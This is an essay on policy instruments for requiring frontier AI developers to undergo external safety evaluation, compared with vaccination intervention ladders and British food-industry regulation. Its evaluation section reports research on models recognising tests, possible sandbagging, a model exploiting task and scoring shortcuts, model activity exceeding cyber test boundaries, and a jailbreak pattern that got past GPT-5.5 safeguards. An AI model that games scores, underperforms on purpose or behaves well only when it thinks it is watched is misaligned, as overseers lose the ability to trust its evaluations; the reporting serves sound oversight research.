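# Policy instruments for requiring AI developers to undergo external safety evaluation

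## What it means to require an outside safety evaluation

In an external safety evaluation, people outside the company that developed an AI model examine the model, or the company's safety practices, to find out whether the model could cause serious harm. The developers in question are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. Outside testing began voluntarily, with a few of these companies allowing it largely on their own terms.

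Governments can ask AI developers to undergo external safety evaluation, reward them for doing so, require them to disclose what testing they do, order audits, or bar a release until a review has taken place. One can rank these options by how much choice they leave the company, as public health officials do with vaccination policies. But the duty itself has many parts that can vary, and two laws that both require "external evaluation" can require very different things.

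### What an evaluator examines

Outside evaluators can examine four things. The first is a model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can help a beginner produce a pathogen or break into a computer network when someone tries hard to make it do so. The second is the model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving users or sabotaging a task. The third is the safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and refusal training meant to stop malicious customers from misusing the model. The fourth is the company itself, including who has the power to stop a release, what happens after an incident, and how well the company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

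A good result on one kind of safety evaluation is weak evidence about the others. A capability test usually needs the model's safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do, while a safeguard test needs them on and a determined attacker trying to get past them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a safeguard test of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. The testers built custom software around the model and found a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

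Testing a model also differs from auditing its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute. An audit checks whether a developer's practices meet a stated standard, and may or may not include tests of the model. A developer with a dangerous model could therefore pass an audit if the standard only requires it to follow its own written policy. Conversely, a model could do well in tests while its developer keeps the weights on a badly protected server.

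Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, partly because a model can do harm even when the company uses it only internally. They wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. They describe four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on information the company provides to audits rigorous enough to rule out deliberate deception, and they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The closest example was a review by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which they count among the first audits at the lowest level.

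### Employees, contractors and independent bodies

A developer's own staff know the model best, but they also have the strongest reason to find it safe, because their employer wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow a review's scope or sign off early.

Hiring a contractor brings in fresh expertise but leaves the developer with most of the control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three jobs an outsider may do: confirm the developer's own work, test the model using the outsider's own methods, or supplement the developer's staff when they lack skills or time. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats all three as third-party assessment, although the last provides little check on the developer. The terms of the contract matter as much as the type of job. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external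 testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements, which call the evaluator a "Supplier", make the outputs of unreleased models confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

An independent evaluator does not need the developer's goodwill for its appointment, income, access or freedom to publish, and it decides for itself how to test. Independence comes in degrees. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, do not depend on developers' fees, but under voluntary agreements they still need developers to grant them access. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that include compulsory disclosure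 of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Professional standards like these cannot give an evaluator access if the company refuses, and compelling that access is the one thing that only a legal duty can add.

Some tests are also very hard for outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method and results. Their criticism led to changes in the final procedure, but the evidence still came from OpenAI's own experiments.

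### What the evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It grades access to the model on a scale common in software testing.

| Access to the model | What the evaluator can do | What this adds | Main risk to the developer |
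|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | Use the released product as any customer would | Little: guardrails and usage limits hide what the model can do, and any discovery comes after release | Minimal |
| Black-box | Query the unreleased model and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning or with its safeguards off | A chance to find dangers before release | Modest |
| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals; train the model further on chosen data | Steadier estimates, and behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out | Clues to the model's size and design |
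| White-box | Inspect and alter all internal states; train the model towards any chosen goal | Hidden behaviour that questions and answers miss entirely | Reconstruction of parts of the model, or even its weights |

A developer can give an evaluator white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. The evaluator can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

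The information developers share with evaluators varies widely. At minimum, a developer gives a yes-or-no statement about its internal results, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At most, the evaluator reads full internal reports, transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards, and a breakdown of the training data. The time allowed varies too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun those that failed.

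Most evaluators still have the lower levels of access listed near the top of the table. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, only a select few evaluators received early or privileged access, and that grey-box and white-box access remained highly limited.

### Seven questions to ask of any instrument

Seven questions are enough to describe any law, agreement or bill in this field.

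1. Who is covered? Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds such as computing power or number of users imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to keep the power to replace the measure as well as the number. A badly drawn line can empty a law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave.
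2. What triggers the duty? It could be a release, a date in the calendar, a new capability or an accident. Developers change their systems constantly, and an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a duty that bites only at release leaves later updates unexamined.
3. Who evaluates? The main candidates are a government agency, a contractor, and an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or recognises for the purpose. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.
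4. Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays? An evaluator that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be gentle. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead.
5. What access does the evaluator get, to the model and to documents, and for how long?
6. Who sees the result? It may go to the developer alone, to a regulator, or to the public. Publishing a method in full helps others check it but may also help them reproduce a dangerous capability, and evaluators at a meeting described by the UK AI Security Institute left open what they should share.
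7. What follows a bad result? The answer may be nothing at all, or it may be publicity, an order to fix the fault, a fine, or a ban on release.

Larkspur is an invented company in an invented country, where the law covers any developer that, like Larkspur, spends more than $500 million a year on training. It must undergo an outside evaluation when it plans to release a model more capable than its last. The regulator picks one of five licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) at random and pays it from a levy on all covered developers. The IVO gets 20 business days of grey-box access, along with a version of the model without safeguards and Larkspur's internal test reports. It finds that the unprotected model gives a beginner serious help in attacking a hospital network, and that the safeguards stop most but not all such requests. Larkspur's board and the regulator receive the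 full report, and the public gets a summary. Larkspur must then fix the safeguards or explain in writing why it will not. It would pay a fine for refusing the evaluation, but the law gives no one the power to stop the release.

This is a mandate, a legal duty backed by a penalty. If the law let the regulator block the release until the IVO was satisfied, it would be compulsion, because Larkspur could no longer choose to pay the fine and release anyway. If Larkspur instead picked the IVO, paid it and kept the report to itself, it would only be buying consulting, though the statute could still call this an independent external evaluation.

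### Why a developer might say no

A company can believe that outside evaluation is good for the public and still decline it. The most obvious reason is delay. Twenty business days is most of a month, which matters when companies are racing each other, and the model may change so much in that time that the evaluator has tested something different. Evaluation also takes money and attention. Someone has to build secure access, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a great deal of time and computing power.

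Leaks are a more serious worry. Evaluators may learn how the model works or how to defeat its safeguards, and an evaluator who serves several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners running cyber evaluations had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries. If a test finds something alarming, the developer may get bad publicity while a competitor that never ran the test gets none.

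Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of this with measures common in other industries, such as accounts that expire, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessment, so the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference seems weak, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access over short periods, which reveals little about whether they would want deeper or longer access.

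Developers may also object that rivals could skip evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the least careful. Less cautious firms can also make similar safety claims for less money. A developer with this concern might refuse to go first but support a law that binds everyone. A uniform requirement would address this objection but not the worry about leaks, which may grow as more evaluators see more models.

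### What an evaluation cannot yet show

When testers fail to find a dangerous capability, they may not have tried hard enough. In a UK AISI cyber exercise that OpenAI describes, allowing 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so a score like this is a lower bound on what the model can do.

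Scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring.

A harder problem is that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, and among the closed models the newest in each family did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice than a measure of what they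 notice unprompted. The scores also don't show that models act on what they notice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models studied, simple statistical probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using only the model's internal states.

It is less clear whether this recognition changes behaviour. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. It did not, but Apollo judged that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against none in the comparison cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence from other work. One group found that reasoning models behave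 much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, but an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines some results more than others. If a model shows a dangerous capability in a test, it has that capability, whether or not it believed it was being tested, provided the testers have ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. One possible remedy is to alter the model's internal states so that it acts as if it were not being tested. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators do not have.

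## The vaccination ladder, from persuasion to compulsion

Governments have tried to raise vaccination rates with leaflets, reminders, cash, lotteries, fines and exclusion from school. Public health ethicists rank policies like these by how much choice each one leaves people, and they call the ranking an intervention ladder. The best-known version is in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a report by a British body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology. It has eight rungs. Starting with the least intrusive, a government can:

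1. do nothing, or simply monitor the situation;
2. provide information, for example through a campaign to get people walking more;
3. enable choice, by offering a stop-smoking programme or building cycle lanes;
4. guide choice by changing the default, as when a restaurant serves a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips;
5. guide choice through incentives, such as tax breaks on bicycles for commuters;
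6. guide choice through disincentives, such as taxes on cigarettes;
7. restrict choice, for example by removing unhealthy ingredients from food;
8. eliminate choice, as when the state isolates patients with an infectious disease whether they agree or not.

A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung. It should have clear evidence that the policy will work, and the benefit should outweigh the loss of liberty. The examples come from across public health, and their targets differ. Removing an ingredient from food, for instance, is a rule for manufacturers, and policies aimed at companies have a separate ladder.

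### A ladder for vaccination

In 2019, the philosopher Alberto Giubilini arranged childhood vaccination policies on a ladder according to how much control each takes from people over their judgments and choices. He calls a policy coercive when it leaves someone no reasonable alternative to doing what the government wants.

| Rung | What the government does | Why it ranks where it does |
|---|---|---|
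| Persuasion | Gives parents facts and reasons | Parents can weigh the reasons and still refuse |
| Nudging | Vaccinates children at school unless their parents opt out | It gets round careful thought, though refusing stays easy |
| Financial incentives | Pays parents who vaccinate | A poor parent may be unable to turn the money down |
| Withholding benefits | Stops childcare payments to parents who refuse | Parents already count on this money, so they feel a loss |
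| Tax on refusal | Charges parents who refuse | It takes money that parents already have |
| Exclusion | Bars unvaccinated children from school or day care | Money cannot fully make up for what the child misses |
| Compulsion | Makes refusal illegal, with penalties from a small fine to prison | It allows heavier penalties, and many people dislike breaking the law |

Giubilini treats this order as provisional because the size of a payment or penalty matters as well as its type. Threatening to take $57 from a parent will usually put more pressure on them than offering $57, since people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But an offer of $150 might put more pressure on them than the threat. A $5 payment probably restricts most parents in a rich country less than a nudge does.

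Giubilini also has to decide whose loss of choice counts. Suppose one policy restricts one person by 50 on a 100-point scale and leaves 999,999 others unrestricted, while another restricts all million people by 49. The second policy is slightly better for the worst-off person, but its total restriction is 49 million, against 50 under the first. Giubilini prefers the first. His rule is to protect the person whom a policy restricts most, unless that would mean restricting too many others. He gives no formula for how many is too many, and he admits that the rule rests on an intuition.

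His vocabulary can mislead. He calls exclusion from school "mandatory" vaccination and keeps "compulsory" for laws that make refusal illegal. By the definitions that fitted Larkspur, even his top rung is only a mandate if the penalty is a fine, because a parent could pay and keep refusing. Compulsion would mean vaccinating a child over the parents' objection. Saunders (2022), in *How Mandatory can We Make Vaccination?*, finds both uses of "compulsory" in the literature and gives an example of the resulting confusion. In August 2020 Australia's prime minister told one radio station that he expected COVID-19 vaccination to be as mandatory as possible, then told another later that morning that it would not be compulsory.

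### How the least restrictive alternative picks a rung

The ladder only ranks policies, so ethicists use the principle of the least restrictive alternative to choose among them. If two policies would achieve a goal equally well and are otherwise morally equal, a government should choose the one that restricts liberty less.

In practice, officials set a goal, rule out the policies that would not reach it, and choose the least coercive one that remains. Suppose 90% of children in a district have had the measles vaccine and officials want 95%, which is roughly the level needed for herd immunity. At that level, so many people are immune that an outbreak is very unlikely and even unvaccinated people are protected. Officials expect an information campaign to raise coverage to 91%, vaccination at school with an opt-out to raise it to 96%, and exclusion of unvaccinated children to raise it to 98%.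 Only the last two would reach the goal, and officials should choose vaccination with an opt-out because it is less coercive.

In a neighbouring district the answer could be different. An opt-out works on parents who never found time to visit the doctor, but parents with a religious objection will fill in the form. If most unvaccinated children there have parents who object, exclusion may be the lowest rung that works. Applying the principle therefore requires a forecast of how people will respond, and officials often lack a good one.

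In 2007, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics applied its own ladder to routine childhood vaccination in Britain and settled on a rung near the bottom, a voluntary scheme. It found too little justification for payments or for what it called quasi-mandatory rules, which penalise people who refuse without an exemption. It thought such rules were easier to justify for a highly contagious and serious disease like smallpox, or for a serious disease close to eradication.

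The choice of rung also depends on how a government describes its goal. On Giubilini's ladder, compulsion is a last resort only if herd immunity is the sole aim, and he does not think it is. His *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination* draws an analogy with taxation. As Saunders summarises this line of argument, fairness requires everyone to help preserve herd immunity, even if one person's vaccination makes no significant difference to anyone else. If sharing the burden fairly is part of the goal, a voluntary scheme that reaches 95% coverage can still fail, because some of the remaining 5% have left the work to others. Libertarians deny that fairness can justify imposing duties on people who never agreed to them.

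### What "mandatory" covers

Both ladders treat each type of policy as a single rung, which is too coarse for mandates. Attwell and Navin (2019) describe a mandate by four features: scope (which vaccines the law requires), sanctions (the kind of penalty), severity (how much of that penalty the state imposes), and selectivity (how the authorities enforce the rule and whom they exempt). Together, these features determine what they call salience, the size of the burden the state places on unvaccinated people.

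In *Convergence on Coercion*, the political scientists Attwell and Hannah (2022) studied four places that tightened their childhood vaccination rules between 2015 and 2017. Three of them show how widely policies called "mandates" can differ.

| | Australia | Italy | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the new law | 2015 | 2017 | 2015 |
| Diseases covered | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| What refusing parents face | Loss of cash payments and childcare subsidies | Loss of a place in early education, and fines | Loss of a place in school or day care |
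| Exemptions | Medical only | No conscientious objection | Medical only |
| Coverage around the time of the change | 92% of five-year-olds up to date (2014) | 85% for measles, mumps and rubella (2015) | 92.8% of school starters up to date (2015–16) |

Exemption rules alone can move a policy several rungs on the ladder. Before 2015, Australian parents who didn't vaccinate their children could keep their benefits by talking to a medical provider and registering as conscientious objectors. Giubilini points out that a mandate with such an easy exemption restricts people no more than a nudge does.

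Mandates for adults during the COVID-19 pandemic varied just as much. *Health policy under the microscope*, a 2023 article on policy design, describes mandates for all adults in Austria, Indonesia and Ecuador, for people over 60 in Greece, and for certain workers in France, Germany and Hungary. Penalties ranged from fines to suspension from work and, at the extreme, prison. Researchers do not agree on which countries have a mandate. *Childhood Mandatory Vaccinations*, a 2024 review, found at least one mandatory childhood vaccine in 13 of 30 European countries and listed Australia among the countries with no obligation.

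Saunders would probably agree with that last classification. He counts a law as a true mandate only if anyone it covers who refuses breaks the law. A law that leaves people free to refuse but makes refusal expensive sets a price. A driver who pays a parking fine has done something wrong, unlike one who pays the same amount to park. Australia set a price, since parents who refuse lose money but break no law. California's rule also seems to fall short of a mandate, because a family can lawfully teach an unvaccinated child at home. Italy has a true mandate because it fines parents who refuse.

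A financial charge can still burden people more than a mandate. Saunders compares a government that requires vaccination and fines refusers £5, another that requires it and fines them £5,000, and a third that taxes the unvaccinated £5,000 without requiring vaccination. The £5,000 fine is the hardest to justify. There is no simple answer as to whether the £5 fine or the £5,000 tax is harder to justify, because the fine removes the legal permission to refuse, while the tax removes the practical choice. People may not notice the difference, since they sometimes treat a fine as a price worth paying and sometimes see a charge from the state as a punishment.

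Saunders adds an option that neither ladder contains, which is to require something smaller rather than apply less pressure. A government could oblige everyone to attend an appointment at a vaccine clinic, under threat of a penalty, but leave them free to refuse the injection. This would reach people who had been putting it off and let a nurse answer the worries of those with doubts. Saunders does not claim that the policy is best, only that governments choose both how much pressure to apply and what to require.

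### The evidence on each rung

Attempts to persuade parents to vaccinate their children often disappoint. In a randomised trial from 2014, Nyhan and colleagues gave parents different messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and the diseases it prevents. None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate, and some made them less willing. How doctors raise the subject may matter more. Opel and colleagues found in 2013 that 26% of parents resisted when the doctor assumed that the child would have the vaccines, compared with 83% when the doctor asked what the parents wanted to do. However, the researchers observed consultations without assigning doctors an approach, so doctors may have asked the open question of parents they already expected to refuse.

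Large randomised trials of payments during the pandemic produced conflicting results. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, offered people in Sweden about $24 as their age groups became eligible for the vaccine, and the money raised uptake. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, ran a trial covering all 41,548 adults in a mid-sized German city. Payments had no direct effect on first doses, second doses or boosters, and people who lived with someone offered the money were significantly less likely to get a booster than people in the control group.

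*Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* covers a trial of 6,963 residents of rural Ghana. Researchers randomly assigned villages to see one of four videos: a placebo, a standard health message, or an offer of 20 or 60 cedis for getting vaccinated. Among people whose status the researchers could verify, 36.6% of those offered cash had at least one dose, compared with 30.3% in the placebo group. The published head counts give a slightly smaller gap of about 5 percentage points. The offer of 20 cedis worked better than the offer of 60.

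Reviews of this research tend to find a small positive effect. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* found six studies of cash for COVID-19 vaccination, with increases of 4.2% to 9%, but four of the six measured only what people said they would do if offered money. The effect was stronger among the undecided than among people who had refused. One study found more first doses but no difference in how many people completed the course. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a 2023 review, found little evidence that payments undermine vaccination, but it was published before the German trial's results on other household members.

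The evidence on lotteries is thinner. The same 2023 review cites an analysis of Ohio, where average daily vaccinations rose after the state announced its lottery. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the lottery's effect from that of other changes at the time. An earlier trial gave parents of preschool children cash lottery tickets, and the number of vaccinations their children received rose by 21%.

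Childhood mandates have raised coverage in some places, but by how much is unclear. California's health department reported that 95.6% of children starting school in 2016–17 had all their required vaccines, up 2.8 points in the first year of the new rule and the state's highest recorded rate. Coverage there had been rising since 2012, when the state made exemptions harder to get, so the rule may not explain the whole increase. The effect of mandates is uncertain for the same reason in Australia, where MMR coverage was already increasing, and in Italy, where it began to recover in 2016, the year before the new law. Italy also had a severe measles outbreak in 2017, which may have led some parents to vaccinate their children regardless of the law.

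Comparisons between countries also link mandates to higher coverage, with similar doubts. *Childhood Mandatory Vaccinations* cites research that associated mandates with vaccination rates 3.71% higher for measles and 2.14% higher for whooping cough than in countries without them. *Organisational and Structural Drivers of Childhood Immunisation in the European Region* reviewed five studies and linked higher coverage both to mandates and to harsher penalties. But governments often adopt mandates because coverage is falling, which would make mandates look less effective than they are. Scandinavian countries, however, keep coverage high with recommendations alone, as *Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe* notes, so a mandate is not always necessary.

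Governments may also apply a law differently from how it is written. *Unity in Diversity and Diversity in Unity* found that European countries rarely enforce their fines. In 2020 Gravagna, Becker and colleagues published a survey of national mandates and the penalties for refusing across 193 countries. Attwell and Hannah (2026), in *More Convergence on Coercion*, count it among the strong attempts to catalogue childhood policies but warn that large datasets usually leave out how governments implement their rules. A count of countries with mandates therefore reveals little about how many parents face a real penalty.

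A mandate that works at first may lose its effect over time. In 2011, Abrevaya and Mulligan studied American states that required the chickenpox vaccine and found that the requirement's effect, relative to the general upward trend in vaccination, had more than halved by the fourth year and vanished after six or seven years.

### Objections to ranking policies by liberty

The ethicist Angus Dawson would abandon the ladder altogether. Dawson (2016) argues in *Snakes and Ladders* that it ranks policies only by their effect on liberty, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics also cares about effectiveness, cost and health inequality. Anyone who takes all four seriously cannot rely on a ranking by liberty alone to identify the right policy.

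Dawson also doubts that the rungs are in the right order. Monitoring a disease can take a lot of work, so it is not the same as doing nothing. Building a cycle lane restricts nobody, yet the ladder ranks it above handing out a leaflet. He sees no reason to think taxing tobacco interferes with liberty more than paying smokers to quit, since both push people in the same direction.

His practical complaint is that the ladder leads to poor decisions. Suppose people are drinking more alcohol. Officials who follow the ladder begin by doing nothing and move up a rung each time a policy fails, even though they may already have good evidence that information will not change how much people drink. A higher price might, but it would fall hardest on the poor. Limits on opening hours and places of sale rank higher on the ladder but could be more effective and fairer. Dawson says Britain's coalition government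 used the ladder this way to justify voluntary deals with industry and an information-based approach to health.

Defenders can reply that this misuses the ladder. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics called it "not a formulaic device" and meant it for comparing alternatives by weighing economic and health benefits as well as liberty. The Council also denied that doing nothing is neutral. A government that sets no speed limit, for example, still has to justify the deaths that may follow.

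This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the ladder leaves out other values, but it doesn't answer the alcohol example. Dawson's criticism does apply to Giubilini, who says that governments have a reason to test policies in order from the bottom. A better defence is to give up the trial and error and let officials rule out a rung on evidence from elsewhere, before anyone falls ill while waiting for it to fail. Dawson considers this reading, which he finds in the work of the legal scholar Larry Gostin, and thinks it makes the principle nearly trivial, because nobody would aim to be more restrictive than the goal requires. But governments can have other reasons to be restrictive. Australia and California, for example, both removed exemptions under pressure from campaigners when overall coverage was above 90%, and it is doubtful that they had exhausted milder measures in the districts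 where coverage was low.

Dawson seems to be right that broad types of policy cannot be ranked by how much they restrict people. Giubilini's approach suggests ranking particular policies in a particular place instead. Officials can often judge whether a given fine would restrict parents more than a given payment, even if they cannot say whether fines in general are more restrictive than payments.

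Griffiths and West raise a more basic objection in *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), which is that the Nuffield ladder assumes people have the most autonomy when the government leaves them alone. They propose a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can increase autonomy as well as reduce it. They argue that some interventions increase autonomy even on John Stuart Mill's narrow view of liberty.

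A vaccination clinic that opens in the evening gives working parents an option they did not have. A school vaccination requirement takes a choice away from parents who refuse, but it may allow a child with a weakened immune system to attend safely. A defender of the ladder can accept this and count the freedom a policy creates as well as the freedom it removes, since a policy that restricts somebody still needs a justification. But neither the original ladder nor this revised version provides a way to weigh one family's gain in freedom against another's loss.

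### Why governments climb

The principle that governments should choose the least restrictive alternative predicts their behaviour poorly. *Convergence on Coercion* draws on interviews with officials, experts and campaigners in Italy, France, Australia and California. The four governments had different politics and health systems, and Attwell and Hannah found little sign that the governments had copied one another. They attribute the shift towards coercion to functional pressure, which comes from a threat to the vaccination system itself, and political pressure, which comes from the media, activists and voters.

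Italy and France mainly faced functional pressure. Italy's highest court had ruled in 1999 that a child's right to education came before the vaccine requirement, leaving poorly enforced fines as the only penalty. Later court decisions linked vaccines to autism without scientific basis, and MMR coverage fell from 90% in 2010 to 85% in 2015. Emilia-Romagna brought in its own vaccination rule for nurseries, other regions tried to follow, and regional politicians pressed for a national law. In France, parents went to court because the three mandatory vaccines were available only in combination with voluntary ones. France's highest administrative court gave the government six months to supply separate vaccines or change the law. Manufacturers could not or would not supply them in time, and the government made 11 vaccines mandatory.

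In Australia and California the existing system was working, and the pressure to change it was political. A 2013 Australian government report showed that vaccination coverage was as low as 50% in a few areas. An editor at the *Sunday Telegraph*, a Sydney tabloid, wrote or commissioned more than 35 articles and editorials in a campaign that helped end conscientious objection. In California, a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland infected 131 residents. Parents formed Vaccinate California, and a state senator who was also a doctor used their support to pass a law banning non-medical exemptions.

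Mandates suited all four governments because they are quick and fairly cheap. Building trust takes years of spending on several policies at once, and a government may get little credit for it. A mandate can also satisfy voters who want the state to act against people who refuse vaccination. The study cannot show how often such pressure leads to a mandate, because it covers only places that adopted stricter rules. Governments elsewhere have faced vaccine hesitancy without becoming more coercive.

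The pandemic then produced a second wave of coercive policies, across richer and poorer countries. In their response of May 2026, Attwell and Hannah say that functional and political pressures were often intertwined this time. Vaccination was the main hope of avoiding mass deaths, and governments were desperate to end lockdowns. Many used mandates to reopen their economies, restoring to vaccinated people the freedoms that everyone had lost. Such a policy is a reward for vaccinated people when compared with lockdown, but a penalty for unvaccinated people when compared with life before the pandemic.

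Small design changes also moved these policies up the ladder. Several European countries at first accepted a negative test in place of proof of vaccination, which Attwell and Hannah regard as a nudge. Once a government dropped the test option, people who refused the vaccine had to give up the activities that required proof. Several governments in Southeast Asia declared vaccination voluntary but limited where unvaccinated people could work and travel.

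Attwell is leading a study of what the COVID-19 mandates achieved in the same four places. Its open questions include how the mandates affected uptake. Early, unpublished findings suggest that governments' reasons for ending the mandates were as mixed as their reasons for adopting them, and included the state of the epidemic, ideology, the public mood and party politics. Governments rarely repeal childhood mandates, and in California the fight over them hardened the views of parents who vaccinate and of parents who refuse.

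## Sugar, salt and the food industry as a ladder for companies

Vaccination policies mostly put pressure on parents, but food policy often puts it on companies, because most of the salt people in rich countries eat is already in processed food when they buy it. A government that wants people to eat less salt or sugar can therefore try to change recipes rather than shoppers' behaviour. Britain has used three ways of doing this in the past 25 years, and some other European countries have added a fourth.

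| Rung | Example | What the government wants from a company | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Public Health Responsibility Deal, England, 2011 | To choose its own pledges and report on them | Nothing |
| Monitored target | British salt programme, from 2003 | To cut salt in each type of food by a set amount | Bad publicity and a risk of legislation |
| Avoidable tax | Soft Drinks Industry Levy, UK, 2018 | To cut sugar, or pay | A charge on every litre |
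| Legal limit | Portugal's law on salt in bread | To stay under the limit | It breaks the law |

### Pledges without penalties

Britain's coalition government launched the Responsibility Deal in 2011. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, expected it to bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Companies and other organisations chose from about forty pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a systematic review, counts eight pledges on food, covering calorie labels, front-of-pack labels, fruit and vegetables, salt in catering, and reductions in salt, saturated fat, trans fat and calories.

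Organisations that signed a pledge sent the Department of Health a delivery plan and then an annual progress report. For some pledges the report had to include specific figures, while for others a written update was enough. Nobody independent verified the reports, and there was no penalty for breaking a pledge or for never making one. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the scheme. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, left the alcohol part of the Deal before its launch because they thought it put industry's interests first.

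In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) drew together the results of an independent evaluation. The evaluators analysed pledges and progress reports, interviewed participants and reviewed the evidence on each type of action. They wanted to know how much the Deal added to what organisations were already doing. They judged that it might have encouraged 26% of the actions reported under the food pledges, 15% under physical activity, 11% under alcohol and 7% under health at work. Most of the other actions seemed to have been under way already, and one participant said it was already doing everything it had pledged.

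Companies had good commercial reasons to choose this way, because a pledge that cuts sales reduces their revenue and competitors outside the scheme can pick up the lost customers. Signatories therefore favoured giving consumers information, which rarely changes what people eat or drink. Some food companies told the press that they preferred regulation because it would stop competitors from free riding. By 2015 the salt pledge had 78 participants, but *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* notes that a number of large companies were missing. The pledges for caterers had between 9 and 15 participants each.

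The evaluation cannot show how the Deal affected health, because the evaluators had no baseline from before 2011 and no comparable group of companies outside the scheme. Their percentages also rest on judgements about reports that the companies wrote themselves. Still, the companies had an incentive to exaggerate the Deal's achievements, so the low figures are hard to dismiss. Knai and colleagues add that the Deal may have been a success for business, because in some cases it helped to delay regulation.

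### Salt targets backed by a threat

The earlier salt programme was also voluntary, but companies had much less control over it. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), a regulator independent of ministers, adopted salt reduction as a policy in 2003. After discussions with industry, it set salt targets for 85 categories of food, most of them 10–20% below existing levels, and gave companies four years to meet them. After two years the FSA would review progress and set a further cut of 10–20%, with a deadline two years after the first. It planned to repeat this until adults ate an average of 6 grams of salt a day. Each cut was meant to be too small for shoppers to notice, but a food that lost 15% of its salt in each of three rounds would end up with 39% less.

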